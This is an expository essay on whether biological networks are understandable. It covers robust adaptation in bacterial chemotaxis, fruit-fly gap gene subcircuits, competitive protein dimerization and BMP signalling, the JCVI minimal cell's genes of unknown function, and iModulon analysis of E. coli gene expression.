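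The mechanism has limits. If the cell has 10,000 receptors and the attractant pushes the active fraction below 5%, the cell cannot get back to 500 active receptors even by methylating all of them.

Now suppose that CheB removes methyl groups from active and inactive receptors alike, at a rate $bM$. With $b = 0.01$ per second, the cell again starts with 1,000 methylated receptors and 500 active ones. But when the attractant arrives, activity drops to 250 and stays there, because methyl groups are still removed as fast as they are added. This cell could still adapt if the attractant also slowed CheB down, but the slowing would have to match the loss of activity at every concentration. Here, $b$ would have to fall by exactly half. If it fell by 40%, activity would settle at 417. Barkai and Leibler point out that earlier models of chemotaxis relied on such fine-tuning.

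Their full model has several methyl sites and twelve parameters (nine rate constants and three protein concentrations). They changed all twelve at random by a factor of two, and over 80% of the altered systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Other properties were much more sensitive. Adaptation time varied widely, and the steady activity depends on the amounts of the enzymes. In the example above, 50% more CheR doubles the steady activity to 1,000, but activity still returns to that new level after any change in attractant.

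### Testing the prediction in living cells

In 1999 Alon, Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested these predictions. They deleted the gene for CheR from *E. coli* and added a replacement whose output they could control with a chemical. Then they filmed the cells swimming, with and without a large dose of aspartate.

In the data that biocircuits reproduces, the adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to 1 and the resting tumbling rate rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second as CheR increased from 0.4 to nearly 6 times its normal level. But the ratio of the tumbling rates without and with aspartate stayed between 0.82 and 1.16, with no clear trend (perfect adaptation would give 1). Adaptation was still precise at about 50 times the normal CheR level, so it held over a roughly hundredfold range. It also stayed precise with a twelvefold excess of CheB, an 80% cut in CheY, or the complete loss of CheZ.

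CheA passes phosphate to CheB as well as to CheY, and the phosphate makes CheB work faster. When the researchers replaced CheB with a version that lacks the part that receives the phosphate, the cells still adapted. The result counted against the view, held by many biologists, that this loop produced exact adaptation.

As predicted, one property held steady while the others varied. But the measurement errors were around 5 to 14%, so the experiment cannot distinguish perfect adaptation from a good approximation. It also did not show directly that CheB acts only on active receptors.

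### How many designs can adapt?

In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) argued that any system that adapts perfectly without fine-tuning must use some form of integral control. Wentworth concluded more broadly in *Book Review* that working robustly "forces the use of a handful of understandable structures".

The number of copies of a protein varies from cell to cell, and mutations alter reaction rates. A circuit that works only with exact protein numbers and reaction rates will fail in most cells, so selection should favour circuits that tolerate variation. If only a few such circuits exist, and people can understand each one, then evolution will have produced an understandable circuit without selecting for understandability.

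Wentworth gives another example from Alon's textbook. Some receptors both attach phosphate to a messenger protein and remove it, which seems wasteful but makes the signal independent of the number of receptors. Both rates are proportional to that number, so it cancels out of the steady level of phosphorylated protein. A cell that happens to have 20% more receptors than its neighbour, for example, gets the same signal.

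This argument holds only if few designs are robust, which a computer can check for tiny networks. Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining network topologies that can achieve biochemical adaptation*, searched all networks of three enzymes in which one receives the input, one gives the output and one regulates. There are nine possible links, counting self-regulation, and each can be positive, negative or absent. That makes $3^9 = 19{,}683$ networks, of which 16,038 have a path from input to output, according to *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation*. The researchers tried 10,000 random sets of constants for each network. A set passed if the output responded clearly and then returned close to its starting level.

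Only 395 networks, about 2.5%, passed with at least ten sets of constants. Each contained at least one of two structures. The first is a negative feedback loop with a "buffer" node that adds up the error, as methylation does in *E. coli*. The second is an incoherent feed-forward loop, whose two opposing paths can cancel. If the output is proportional to $I/B$, where $I$ is the input and $B$ is an intermediate protein proportional to $I$, then the steady output does not depend on $I$.

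Requiring ten working sets of constants out of 10,000 is a stricter test of robustness than it sounds. If a circuit has twelve constants and each can take any value in 56% of its range, only about one random set in a thousand will work, so a circuit could tolerate a lot of variation in each constant and barely pass.

Other searches have produced similar results. *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection* (Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler, 2009), the Cell commentary on this work, describes simulations from 2008 in which François and Siggia evolved networks for adaptation, and only two classes of network emerged. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* (2026) used a random search that favours networks with few links. It found 31 of the 395, all in Ma's two families. This helps confirm that the simplest solutions belong to those families, but it concerns the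 same three-node problem.

Artyukhin and colleagues list several limits of the original search. It covered less than 4% of the possible range of constants, and the accompanying mathematical analysis applies only to small disturbances. The same method becomes impractical for larger networks because the number of combinations grows too fast. The adaptive designs also depend on the chemistry. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* repeated the search using circuits in which genes regulate each other and found somewhat different designs.

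### A theorem for networks of any size

Araujo and Liotta (2018) replaced the search with a proof in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*. If a network adapts perfectly, a small change in its input must leave the steady output unchanged. They wrote this requirement as an equation in which a determinant, a number calculated from all the effects of the network's parts on each other, must be zero for every input.

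Each term in the determinant corresponds to one route from input to output, multiplied by factors for feedback loops and for the effect of each remaining part on itself. The terms can add up to zero in only two ways. First, a term can be zero by itself, which happens if some part's rate of change does not depend on its own level. This is true of methylation in the Barkai and Leibler model, where the equation for $dM/dt$ contains $A$ but no separate $M$. Second, terms from two or more parallel routes can cancel, as in the incoherent feed-forward loop.

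Every network capable of robust perfect adaptation, however large, therefore breaks down into modules that each belong to one of two classes, one based on feedback and the other on parallel routes. Ma's two structures are the simplest cases. Larger networks can combine the classes, but this takes at least five nodes, so a search of three-node networks could not have found these combinations. In a 2023 follow-up, *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*, Araujo and Liotta note that signalling and metabolism in real cells can involve hundreds or thousands of proteins.

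This is strong support for the claim that robustness restricts design, but weaker support for the claim that the resulting designs are understandable. Araujo and Liotta allow any subnetwork at certain positions inside a module, so a module could contain a large, tangled network. They also describe a twelve-node network that adapts either as one big feedback module or as a feedback module followed by a balancing one, depending on the reaction rates at two of the nodes. As with the feed-forward loop and its AND or OR logic, the diagram alone does not show how the circuit works.

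### Does the cell need exact adaptation?

The theorem covers only perfect adaptation, and cells may not need perfection. In *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, Mello and Tu built a fuller model of the *E. coli* pathway that includes the phosphate reactions. They derived six conditions for perfect adaptation, one of which requires the ratio between the speeds of CheR and CheB to be the same at every level of methylation. They also doubt that CheR always works at full speed.

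A real cell is unlikely to satisfy all six conditions exactly. Mello and Tu found that near-perfect adaptation is possible over a much larger range of constants, which they think is essential to explaining why real bacteria are robust. They also suggest that unmet conditions could explain why *E. coli* does not adapt perfectly to the amino acid serine. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells.

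If a close approximation is good enough, the theorem does not limit which large networks evolution could use. Ma's search allowed a small remaining error and still found only two families, so the restriction to a few designs seems to hold for networks of three nodes, but nobody has shown that it holds for networks of a hundred.

*E. coli* also has a simpler chemotaxis pathway than most bacteria, which have several versions of its chemotaxis proteins, according to *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011). *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* models one of these species, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, with two sets of receptors that each have their own activity. The model still uses a form of integral feedback. But the paper points out that a network can also adapt through an incoherent feed-forward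 loop, so biologists can't tell which design a new species uses just from seeing it adapt.

A more basic problem is that researchers chose exact adaptation as the function to explain, and selection may have favored something else. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats exact adaptation as a consequence of a reliable way to measure how fast a concentration is changing. Kollmann and colleagues argue that selection should act on the steady level of phosphorylated CheY, because that level has to suit the motor. The Barkai and Leibler model doesn't protect that level against large changes in protein amounts.

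Kollmann and colleagues measured how much those amounts vary. Even among genetically identical cells, the standard deviation for CheY was 67% of the mean, and most of the variation was shared, with the chemotaxis proteins rising and falling together. They then simulated four circuits, all of which adapt precisely. The simplest, the Barkai and Leibler design, could not reproduce the swimming ability of real bacteria when the researchers raised all the proteins together by up to 6.6 times. The circuit found in *E. coli* could, and it was the smallest of the four that coped well enough with natural variation.

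It also has CheZ and the phosphate link from CheA to CheB that turned out to be unnecessary for adaptation. Kollmann and colleagues think this link mainly serves to reduce the effect of random variation in protein levels. Someone who knew only the theory of exact adaptation would have correctly identified the integral feedback but thought this second loop had no purpose.

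## Fly segmentation and protein pairing: networks whose parts do several jobs

In the chemotaxis pathway, some enzymes pass on the signal and others provide adaptation, so biologists can think about the two jobs more or less separately. This is harder when the same parts contribute to several behaviours. Two well-studied examples are the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body and families of proteins that work in pairs.

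### Four genes that divide the embryo

A fruit fly's body consists of segments, and the embryo marks out their positions before any segments are visible. The first cues come from the mother. One of them, the protein Bicoid, is most concentrated near the head and becomes scarcer towards the tail. Four genes, Hunchback, Krüppel, Knirps and Giant, respond to these cues, and each becomes active in broad bands across the embryo. Biologists call them gap genes because a fly that lacks one has a gap in its series of segments.

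All four genes encode transcription factors that repress the other gap genes. Hunchback and Knirps repress each other strongly, as do Krüppel and Giant, and the bands within each pair do not overlap. Neighbouring bands overlap, and the repression between their genes is weaker and lopsided. For example, Knirps represses Krüppel where their bands meet.

A clustering program has nothing to find in this network, because each gene has a link to each of the others. Ignoring direction, there are six links. If we split the genes into two pairs, each pair contains one of the six links but half of the link ends, so the modularity score is

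$$Q = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = -\tfrac{1}{6}$$

which is worse than leaving the network whole. Every other division also scores below zero. Weighting the links by strength would favour pairing Hunchback with Knirps and Krüppel with Giant, and the strong repression within those pairs does explain why the bands are staggered. But some of the bands also move, and their movement depends on the weaker links that run between the pairs.

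### Removing one gene at a time

Verd and colleagues looked for dynamical modules instead. They started from a mathematical model that they had fitted to measured protein levels between 35% and 75% of the embryo's length, counting from the head. In each nucleus, the level $g_a$ of gap protein $a$ follows

$$\frac{dg_a}{dt} = R_a\,\phi(u_a) - \lambda_a g_a, \qquad u_a = \sum_b W_{ba}\,g_b + \sum_m E_{ma}\,g_m + h_a$$

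Here $R_a$ is the maximum rate of production and $\lambda_a$ is the rate of decay. $W_{ba}$ is the effect of gap protein $b$ on gene $a$, and $E_{ma}$ is the effect of the mother's protein $m$ on gene $a$. Both are negative for repression. The constant $h_a$ sets a baseline, and $\phi$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A unit in a neural network does much the same calculation, and biologists call such models connectionist.

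The researchers deleted one gene from the model at the start of the last cleavage cycle before the embryo begins to fold. They compared the levels of the remaining proteins with those in the full model at eight time points. In each part of the embryo, one gene was unnecessary.

| Position | Unnecessary gene | Remaining subcircuit | Boundaries between bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | Knirps | Hunchback, Krüppel, Giant | static |
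| 49–59% | Giant | Hunchback, Krüppel, Knirps | static up to 52%, then shifting |
| 61–75% | Hunchback | Krüppel, Knirps, Giant | shifting |

This is less surprising than it looks, because no nucleus expresses more than three of the four genes during the cycle. But the researchers did not expect all three subcircuits to have the same design, known as an AC/DC circuit. In each one, two of the three genes repress each other strongly, and all three form a ring in which each represses the next.

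The mutual repression works as a switch, since whichever gene becomes more active shuts off the other and stays on. A ring of repression tends to turn genes on in sequence. Suppose A represses B, B represses C, and C represses A. While A is high, B stays low, which lets C rise. C then shuts off A, which lets B rise, and B shuts off C. With suitable repression strengths the cycle can repeat forever, but in the fly it fades out.

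### Static and shifting boundaries

The middle subcircuit behaves in both ways. In front of the 52% mark it has more than one stable state for most of the cycle, so a nucleus settles near one of them and the boundaries between bands stay in place. Behind the mark there is only one stable state, and nuclei express a sequence of genes on the way to it, switching from Krüppel to Knirps, for example. The nuclei don't move, but as more of them switch, the boundary between the two bands moves towards the head.

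Mathematicians call such a change in the set of stable states a bifurcation. Between 47% and 61% of the embryo's length, Bicoid falls from 24 to 7 units, and the bifurcation occurs in the model at about 15 units. Changing the level of Caudal, another of the mother's proteins, did not change the bifurcation's position.

The subcircuits, run on their own, reproduced the full model's behaviour fairly well as far back as 63%. Beyond that, the third one failed because its nuclei did not go on from Knirps to Giant as they should. That region may need a fourth subcircuit, but most of its territory lies outside the model's range. The protein measurements came from real embryos, but the researchers removed the genes only on a computer. A mutant fly would not provide the same test because it usually lacks the gene from the beginning.

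### What evolves easily

The gap genes suggest that traits can vary independently without separately wired modules, because a mutation in a shared gene can have a large effect on a behaviour close to a bifurcation and little effect on one far from it. Biologists often argue that organisms need such modules to evolve, since otherwise a mutation that improves one trait would damage others.

Bicoid levels vary by about 15% between fruit fly embryos, which in the model affects only nuclei between 51% and 53%. The boundary has moved much further between species. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita* it lies at about 40%, even though this species probably has more Bicoid, which should have pushed the boundary towards the tail.

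Verd and colleagues found a more likely cause in Krüppel's repression of Hunchback. In the fruit fly model, this repression has a strength close to zero, so the ring in the first two subcircuits is barely closed. Strengthening the repression moves the boundary forward until the whole of the middle subcircuit has shifting bands. The boundary stops there because Krüppel and Giant repress each other too strongly in the front subcircuit. Moving it to 40% requires a second change, such as stronger repression of Giant by Hunchback.

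Genetic evidence from *Megaselia* supports the first of these changes. The existing model of that species is not good enough for a direct comparison of its stable states, so the rest of the explanation is a prediction. It would explain why the extent of the shifting varies among the higher flies while the staggered order of the bands has hardly changed.

The researchers also suggest that fairly small further changes could make the subcircuits oscillate indefinitely, which might help explain how flies evolved from insects that form their segments one after another. *Spatiotemporal analysis of genetic perturbations reveals a genetic cascade* (Ahmadi, Rudolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cascade of genes activates the gap genes in the flour beetle. Ahmadi, Rudolf and colleagues add that biologists still dispute how embryos turn such sequences into stable boundaries.

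### Two behaviours from two genes

Verd and colleagues doubt that the gap genes are a special case. They cite a computer search for networks with two behaviours, reported in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits* (Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues, 2017), but the search was narrower than their description suggests. Jiménez and colleagues described a range of possible wiring, from separate to fully shared, then deliberately looked at the shared end, using two-gene circuits in which both genes are needed for both behaviours.

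They simulated a row of 33 cells in which one of the genes can affect neighbouring cells. The first behaviour was a wave of gene activity spreading outwards from the middle cell. The second was an alternating pattern, in which each active cell keeps its neighbours inactive. Of the 1,200 possible wirings, each tried with ten million sets of constants, 584 could produce the wave and 632 the alternating pattern. Only 258 could produce both. In 72 of these, raising the background activity of one gene switched the network from one behaviour to the other.

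Some of the 72 are "hybrids", which contain a simple wave circuit and a simple alternation circuit laid on top of each other. Others are "emergent". One of these contains the simplest alternation circuit but none of the six simplest wave circuits. It needs all of its links to produce the wave, and it does so by a different mechanism from the simple circuits.

The emergent circuits were as robust as the hybrids. This counts against the idea, raised earlier about chemotaxis, that a demand for robustness alone will lead evolution to designs that people can easily understand. The counterexample is modest, because the researchers did eventually work out how the emergent circuit makes its wave. The fly's AC/DC subcircuits are easier to follow, because each combines a switch and a ring that biologists already understood.

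A larger search adds to the evidence that a circuit's wiring reveals little about its behaviour. In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015), Payne and Wagner examined nearly 17 million circuits built on the same 104 three-gene wirings that Ahnert and Fink studied. Each wiring could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 could perform more than a hundred.

Standard modularity scores can miss a fairly clean division of labour. In *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning*, ten Tusscher and Hogeweg (2011) simulated the evolution of embryos that had to form both segments and distinct body regions. Some lineages evolved most of their segments first, while others evolved segments and regions together. Two methods of calculating the modularity score Q rated both kinds of network as equally non-modular. The researchers then stripped each network down to the parts it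 needed for each job and found that only the segments-first networks used largely independent parts for the two jobs.

### Proteins that compete for partners

Many proteins work only in pairs, called dimers. In several large families of transcription factors, each protein can pair with many of the others, and different pairs can switch on different genes. Because the proteins compete for partners, changing the amount of one also affects pairs that do not include it.

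Parres-Gold, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Computation by Competitive Protein Dimerization Networks*, studied what such networks could compute. Their results come entirely from models. For each pair of proteins there is an affinity, which measures how tightly they bind. For proteins A and B it is

$$K_{AB} = \frac{[AB]}{[A]\,[B]}$$

where the brackets stand for concentrations once binding has settled down. The total amount of each protein is fixed, so in a network of three proteins

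$$A_{total} = [A] + 2[AA] + [AB] + [AC]$$

and likewise for B and C. One protein is the input, whose total amount varies, and the concentration of one kind of pair is the output. A computer solves the equations for each level of the input. With realistic binding rates, the pairs take between two minutes and two hours to settle after a change, which is usually faster than a cell can change its protein levels.

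Three proteins are enough for a "bump" response, in which the output appears only at intermediate levels of the input. Let A be the input and C paired with itself be the output. A binds B strongly and C weakly, and B binds C strongly. Without A, B occupies all of the C and there is no output. Adding some A draws B away and frees C to pair with itself. Once A has taken all of the B, further A binds C, and the output falls again.

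For example, suppose there are 100 units each of B and C. A always displaces C from B, and C binds itself ten times as tightly as it binds A (with $K_{CC} = 1$). The equations then give

| Total A | A–B pairs | B–C pairs | A–C pairs | C–C pairs (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 23 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 35 | 30 |
| 400 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 11 |
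| 1,100 | 100 | 0 | 97 | 1 |

The amount of B determines where the bump is. With 300 units of B instead of 100, there is no output until A passes 200, and output peaks when A is at 300 rather than 100. Two types of cell could therefore contain the same three proteins but respond to different levels of the same signal.

### Larger networks and the comparison with neural networks

Parres-Gold and colleagues then looked for networks that perform logic on three inputs, each either present or absent. Networks of ten proteins could perform all 54 distinct three-input functions, and six proteins were enough for half of them. One of the 54 functions produces an output if exactly two inputs are present or if none are. Building it from two-input AND and OR gates would take at least 11 gates. A computer tuned the affinities and protein amounts separately for each function, so the 54 functions do not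 all come from one network.

Changing only the amounts of the proteins can also change a network's function. One seven-protein network works as an AND gate with one set of amounts and as a NOR gate with another. To test the limits of this, the researchers gave networks random affinities and tuned only the amounts. They took the idea from neural network research, where a large enough network with random weights can compute a very wide range of functions if only its last layer is trained.

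Nearly all of the random eight-protein networks could reproduce 80% of the one-input responses that the researchers had found in networks of that size. This result depends on a generous test, in which the researchers could choose a different protein pair as the output for each response and accepted any match within a factor of ten at every input level. Switching between responses almost always meant changing the amount of at least one protein a hundredfold or more. Smaller, random changes in the amounts typically altered the output by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5.

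Unlike a weight in a neural network, protein binding cannot make a signal larger. Adding a hundred molecules of one protein can change the number of any other pair by at most a hundred. Signals therefore fade as they pass from pair to pair, which limits how complicated a response can be.

Parres-Gold and colleagues use the comparison to argue against dismissing tangled protein networks as accidents of gene duplication. They are right that a network could be useful whatever its origin. If duplication and drift produced a family of proteins with haphazard affinities, selection could still make the family useful by adjusting how much of each protein a cell makes. But the simulations show only that such networks could compute these functions, and measurements are needed to show that cells use them.

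*Programmable DNA-Based Dimerization Networks for Dynamic and Competitive Control of Transcription* (2026) describes a simple laboratory version of such a network, built from DNA strands that pair in many combinations, only one of which activates transcription. As the researchers added more kinds of strand, the output fell in inverse proportion to the size of the network, as a simple model of competition predicts.

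### BMP signals in living cells

Bone morphogenetic proteins, or BMPs, are signalling molecules that help form the skeleton, kidneys, eyes and brain. There are about ten main BMPs, and their receptors are built from seven kinds of subunit, four of type I and three of type II. A BMP brings together two subunits of each type, and the resulting complex activates proteins called SMADs, which switch on genes. Most BMPs can bind several receptors, and most receptors can bind several BMPs.

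Klumpe, Langley and colleagues (2022), in *The context-dependent, combinatorial logic of BMP signaling*, measured how living cells respond to mixtures of BMPs. They engineered mouse mammary cells to glow when the SMADs were active, and a robot exposed the cells to all 45 pairs of ten BMPs in various ratios. The cells responded to most pairs about as strongly as they did to the stronger of the two BMPs alone. But some BMPs that had similar effects alone had different effects in combination. For example, BMP4 and BMP5 each activated the cells strongly, but adding BMP10 to BMP4 reduced the response below that of either one alone, while adding it to BMP5 had only a weak effect.

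In the mammary cells, the researchers sorted the ten BMPs into five groups whose members were interchangeable. The groups changed when the researchers altered the cells' receptors. Adding a receptor that these cells normally lack made eight of the ten BMPs interchangeable. Cutting the level of another receptor by more than 80% turned BMP9 from the strongest activator into a weak one.

This helps explain why, in developing mice, BMP9 can replace BMP10 in the blood vessels but not in the heart. In the cells Klumpe studied, the two proteins were interchangeable only when the receptor ACVRL1 was present, and this receptor is found in the blood vessels but not in the heart.

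The researchers measured the effect of the receptors, but their explanation for it comes from a model. In the model, BMPs compete for a limited supply of receptors, and some complexes form easily but signal only weakly. BMP10 suppresses BMP4 by pushing it into these complexes. The researchers fitted the model 6,000 times and found nine sets of constants that matched the data. Competition could therefore account for the results, but the measurements do not determine the details.

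Su, Murugan and colleagues (2022), in *Ligand-receptor promiscuity enables cellular addressing*, propose a reason for such a system. In their model, different mixtures of two BMPs could each activate a different one of five cell types distinguished by their receptors. Pairing each BMP with its own receptor worked less well. The researchers tuned the affinities for this purpose, so the result shows a possible advantage but does not establish that the pathway evolved for this reason.

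Some biologists see signalling pathways in general as a kind of neural network. Britto Bisso, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning*, compare the affinities between signals and receptors to weights, and quote Dennis Bray's 1995 description of interacting proteins as "neural networks trained by evolution". They present the idea as an open question. The analogy seems loose for BMPs because they compete for receptors. If one BMP binds a receptor more tightly, less of that receptor is left for the others, whereas a programmer can change one weight in a neural network without changing the rest.

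### Whether people can understand these networks

Splitting the gap gene network into subcircuits does not simplify it much, because each subcircuit leaves out only one of the four genes. It is more useful to know that nuclei in front of the 52% mark settle into one of several stable states, while those behind it go through a sequence of states. Nobody could have worked out this short description from the wiring diagram, which is the same on both sides of the mark.

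The gap genes are legible only to someone who has a good dynamical model of them, and few networks have been modeled that well. Verd and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach but expect it to ease as measurements improve. Their way of removing genes also relies on different genes being active in different places, so it would need changes to work on a network inside a single cell.

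Small dimerization networks are legible too, because you can trace the chain of displaced partners by hand, as with the bump. But ten proteins can form 55 kinds of pair, and tracing every displacement among them may take as long as solving the equations. Even a complete table of affinities would not be enough to predict a natural network's response, which also depends on how much of each protein the cell contains.

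Researchers have nevertheless made successful predictions about one natural network of this kind. In *Mechanistic modeling reveals a configurable AP-1 network governing cell-state heterogeneity*, Degefu, Bujnowska and colleagues (2026) studied five AP-1 proteins, which pair up to regulate genes, in 19 melanoma cell lines. If each protein's level is either high or low, there are 32 possible combinations. They saw 24 of these in individual cells, but only six were common in several lines.

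In their model, proteins compete for partners, and some pairs switch on the genes for their own members. After a drug blocked a growth signal called the MAPK pathway, many cells moved into a drug-resistant state with low FRA1, high cJUN and high FRA2. The model predicted that removing cJUN or adding extra FRA1 would counteract the shift, and experiments confirmed both predictions. This is better evidence of understanding than a good fit to existing data, even though the measurements only loosely determine the model's constants. For the most varied cell lines, more than 10% of the four million simulations were compatible with the measurements.

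## The minimal cell: how much of a whole organism is understood

Alon's textbook describes circuits that biologists have explained. A reader of Wentworth's review objected that this makes the book weak evidence about the rest of biology, since a circuit nobody understands is unlikely to get into a textbook. Another reader added that the same bias affects each example. Biologists detect simple connections more easily than loops and tangles, so their map of a network is probably simpler than the network itself.

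Wentworth called the first objection natural, but replied that people can show a system is understandable by understanding it, while they can never be certain that it is opaque. Failing to understand a system is some evidence that it is opaque, but how much depends on who tried and how hard. Wentworth had declared many systems in several fields hopelessly opaque, and says he was wrong about most of them.

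Bayes' rule gives his point about failure an exact form. Suppose researchers always fail on opaque systems, and fail on understandable ones with probability $f$. After a failure,

$$\frac{P(\text{opaque}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{understandable}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{1}{f}\times\frac{P(\text{opaque})}{P(\text{understandable})}$$

If their methods can explain nine out of ten understandable systems, $f$ is 0.1 and a failure multiplies the odds of opacity by ten. If the methods can explain only one in ten, $f$ is 0.9 and a failure raises the odds by 11%.

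A whole organism is a better test than more textbook examples, because the test covers every gene, including those no one can explain.

### Removing genes until the cell fails

The organism with the most nearly complete parts list is a bacterium from the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in the United States. Researchers there started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which has a small genome and no cell wall. In 2010 they built a synthetic version of its chromosome and transplanted it into a related species. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn1.0, had 901 genes.

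The researchers first tried to design a smaller genome from what biologists already knew about the genes. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that this design did not produce a living cell. They then used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a chromosome and usually disable any gene they land in. Cells that keep growing with an insertion in a gene can do without that gene. The surviving cells never had insertions in 240 of the genes and often had them in 432. Losing any of the other 229 slowed growth to some degree.

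Testing genes one at a time can mislead, because a cell may survive losing either of two genes but not both. The 432 dispensable genes form 93,096 pairs, and losing both genes in any pair could be fatal. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* describes how the team minimised each eighth of the chromosome separately and then combined the pieces, keeping some genes that cells could lose individually but not together.

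Clyde Hutchison and colleagues published the result, JCVI-syn3.0, in 2016. It has 473 genes, 438 of which encode proteins. It doubles about every three hours, compared with one hour for the original, and tends to grow into filaments and bubbles. A later version, syn3A, has 493 genes, divides more normally and doubles in about two hours or less.

### How many genes nobody could explain

In 2016 biologists could not give a specific function for 149 of the minimal cell's 473 genes, or 31%, even though the cell had been stripped of nearly every gene it could spare. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) divides these into 84 with a generic prediction, such as the kind of reaction an enzyme carries out, and about 65 with no known function. These gaps gave the readers' objection some support.

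The number of genes with unknown functions has fallen since then. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* (Antczak, Michaelis and Wass, 2019) used computer predictions to assign functions to 66 of the 149. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (2019) lists 91 of syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes as unclear. By 2026, Mushegian and colleagues had a list of 56 genes in syn3.0 without any informative prediction, and they found clues to 16, leaving 40.

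The 2026 list of 40 unknown genes leaves out genes with a generic prediction, so the 65 completely unknown genes are a closer starting point for comparison than the earlier 149 unknowns. Most of the new functions are predicted from a protein's resemblance to better-known proteins, which may not explain why the cell needs the protein. For example, one essential gene encodes a relative of a bacterial toxin, but mutations have replaced the four parts that make the toxin work, and the minimal cell lives in a rich broth with no parasites or competitors. Mushegian and colleagues conclude that the protein must have some other role, which they cannot identify.

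The 56 proteins tend to be short, but they have about as much disordered structure as the cell's other proteins. The main difference is that 61% of them contain no recognisable domain, a stretch of protein conserved across many species, compared with 11% of all proteins in the minimal cell. Biologists usually work out what a protein does by finding a better-studied relative, so proteins without known relatives will remain unexplained longest. This suggests that the proteins' functions are still unknown more because of the method than because the proteins are unusually complicated.

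Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggested starting with the functions an engineer would have to include in a cell. They argue that evolution builds functions out of whatever structures already exist, so the parts often look improvised. Researchers have since proposed that some of the genes of unknown function neutralise toxic by-products of metabolic mistakes or clear away damaged proteins. This partly supports Alon, since the necessary functions are fairly predictable. But someone who knows that a cell must dispose of damaged proteins still has to find out which protein does it.

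Figures for other organisms depend heavily on what counts as known. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* (2026) reports that about 1,600 genes in *E. coli*, or 34%, lack experimental evidence of function. *PomBase in 2026* reports that 616 of fission yeast's 5,058 protein-coding genes, or 12%, have no known role. But it counts a gene as known if biologists can assign it to any broad process, and only 54% of the yeast's genes have a published role based on experiments in that species.

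### A simulation of the whole cell

Researchers can now simulate the minimal cell, syn3A, from birth to division. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) modelled its metabolism, gene activity, growth, chromosome copying and division in three dimensions. The same team's earlier simulations covered only 20 minutes of growth, according to the US National Science Foundation article *From 1 cell to 2*.

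Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that the simulated cell's cycle, averaged over repeated runs, was within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes. The model also matches measured ribosome counts, lifetimes of genetic messages and protein distribution. Chance events make each run different, so the model predicts how much daughter cells vary as well as their average. Some of the agreement comes from the model's inputs, because the team used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth.

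Understanding a cell requires a much shorter account than a simulation like this. Simulating one cell cycle takes six days on two graphics processors, about 82 times as long as the cycle takes in the cell. Finding out what happens when an enzyme works half as fast may take another six days. A simulation can also produce a protein at the measured rate without representing what the protein does, so an accurate division time doesn't mean the unexplained genes have been explained.

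But a simulation can help people find a shorter account. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, studied how the two copies of the chromosome separate. Protein complexes called SMCs pull the DNA into loops, and the result depends on how many SMCs there are, how fast they move and how long they stay attached. The researchers simulated many combinations of these values and found that a single quantity, the effective loop coverage, strongly predicts whether the copies separate. Nobody has yet found a similarly short description of the whole cell.

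### Gene sets that vary together in E. coli

Bernhard Palsson's group has looked for a different kind of short description, one that covers gene activity across a whole genome. They measure the activity of every gene in *E. coli* under many growth conditions, then use a computer to find sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together, without starting from known circuits. They call these sets iModulons.

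The method, independent component analysis, comes from audio engineering. If several microphones record several people talking at once, each microphone picks up a different mixture of the same voices. The computer can recover the voices by looking for signals that are statistically independent of each other. Here each growth condition is like a microphone. If $x_{gc}$ is the change in the activity of gene $g$ under condition $c$, relative to a baseline, then

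$$x_{gc} \approx \sum_k M_{gk}A_{kc}$$

where $M_{gk}$ is the weight of gene $g$ in signal $k$, and $A_{kc}$ is how active that signal is under condition $c$. Suppose a gene has a weight of 0.5 in one signal and 0.2 in another, and the signals have activities of 4 and −5. The predicted change is $2 - 1 = 1$, which means that the gene's activity doubles if the data are in base-2 logarithms.

Most weights are close to zero. The researchers discard these, and the genes that remain in each signal form an iModulon. A gene can belong to more than one iModulon.

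In 2019, *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules* reported 92 signals that explained 68% of the variation in gene activity. In the newer data of Bajpe and colleagues, 115 sets explain 75%, and the researchers matched 77 (67%) to known regulators. The method also works on other bacteria. *Machine learning uncovers independently regulated modules in the Bacillus subtilis transcriptome* found 83 sets that explained 72% of the variation in that species, and 63 (76%) corresponded to a known regulator.

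The matches are better evidence than the share of variation explained, because the computer had no information about the regulators when it formed the sets. It can almost always explain more variation by using more signals. *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets* also reports that five data sets, collected by different groups or with different technologies, gave consistent signals.

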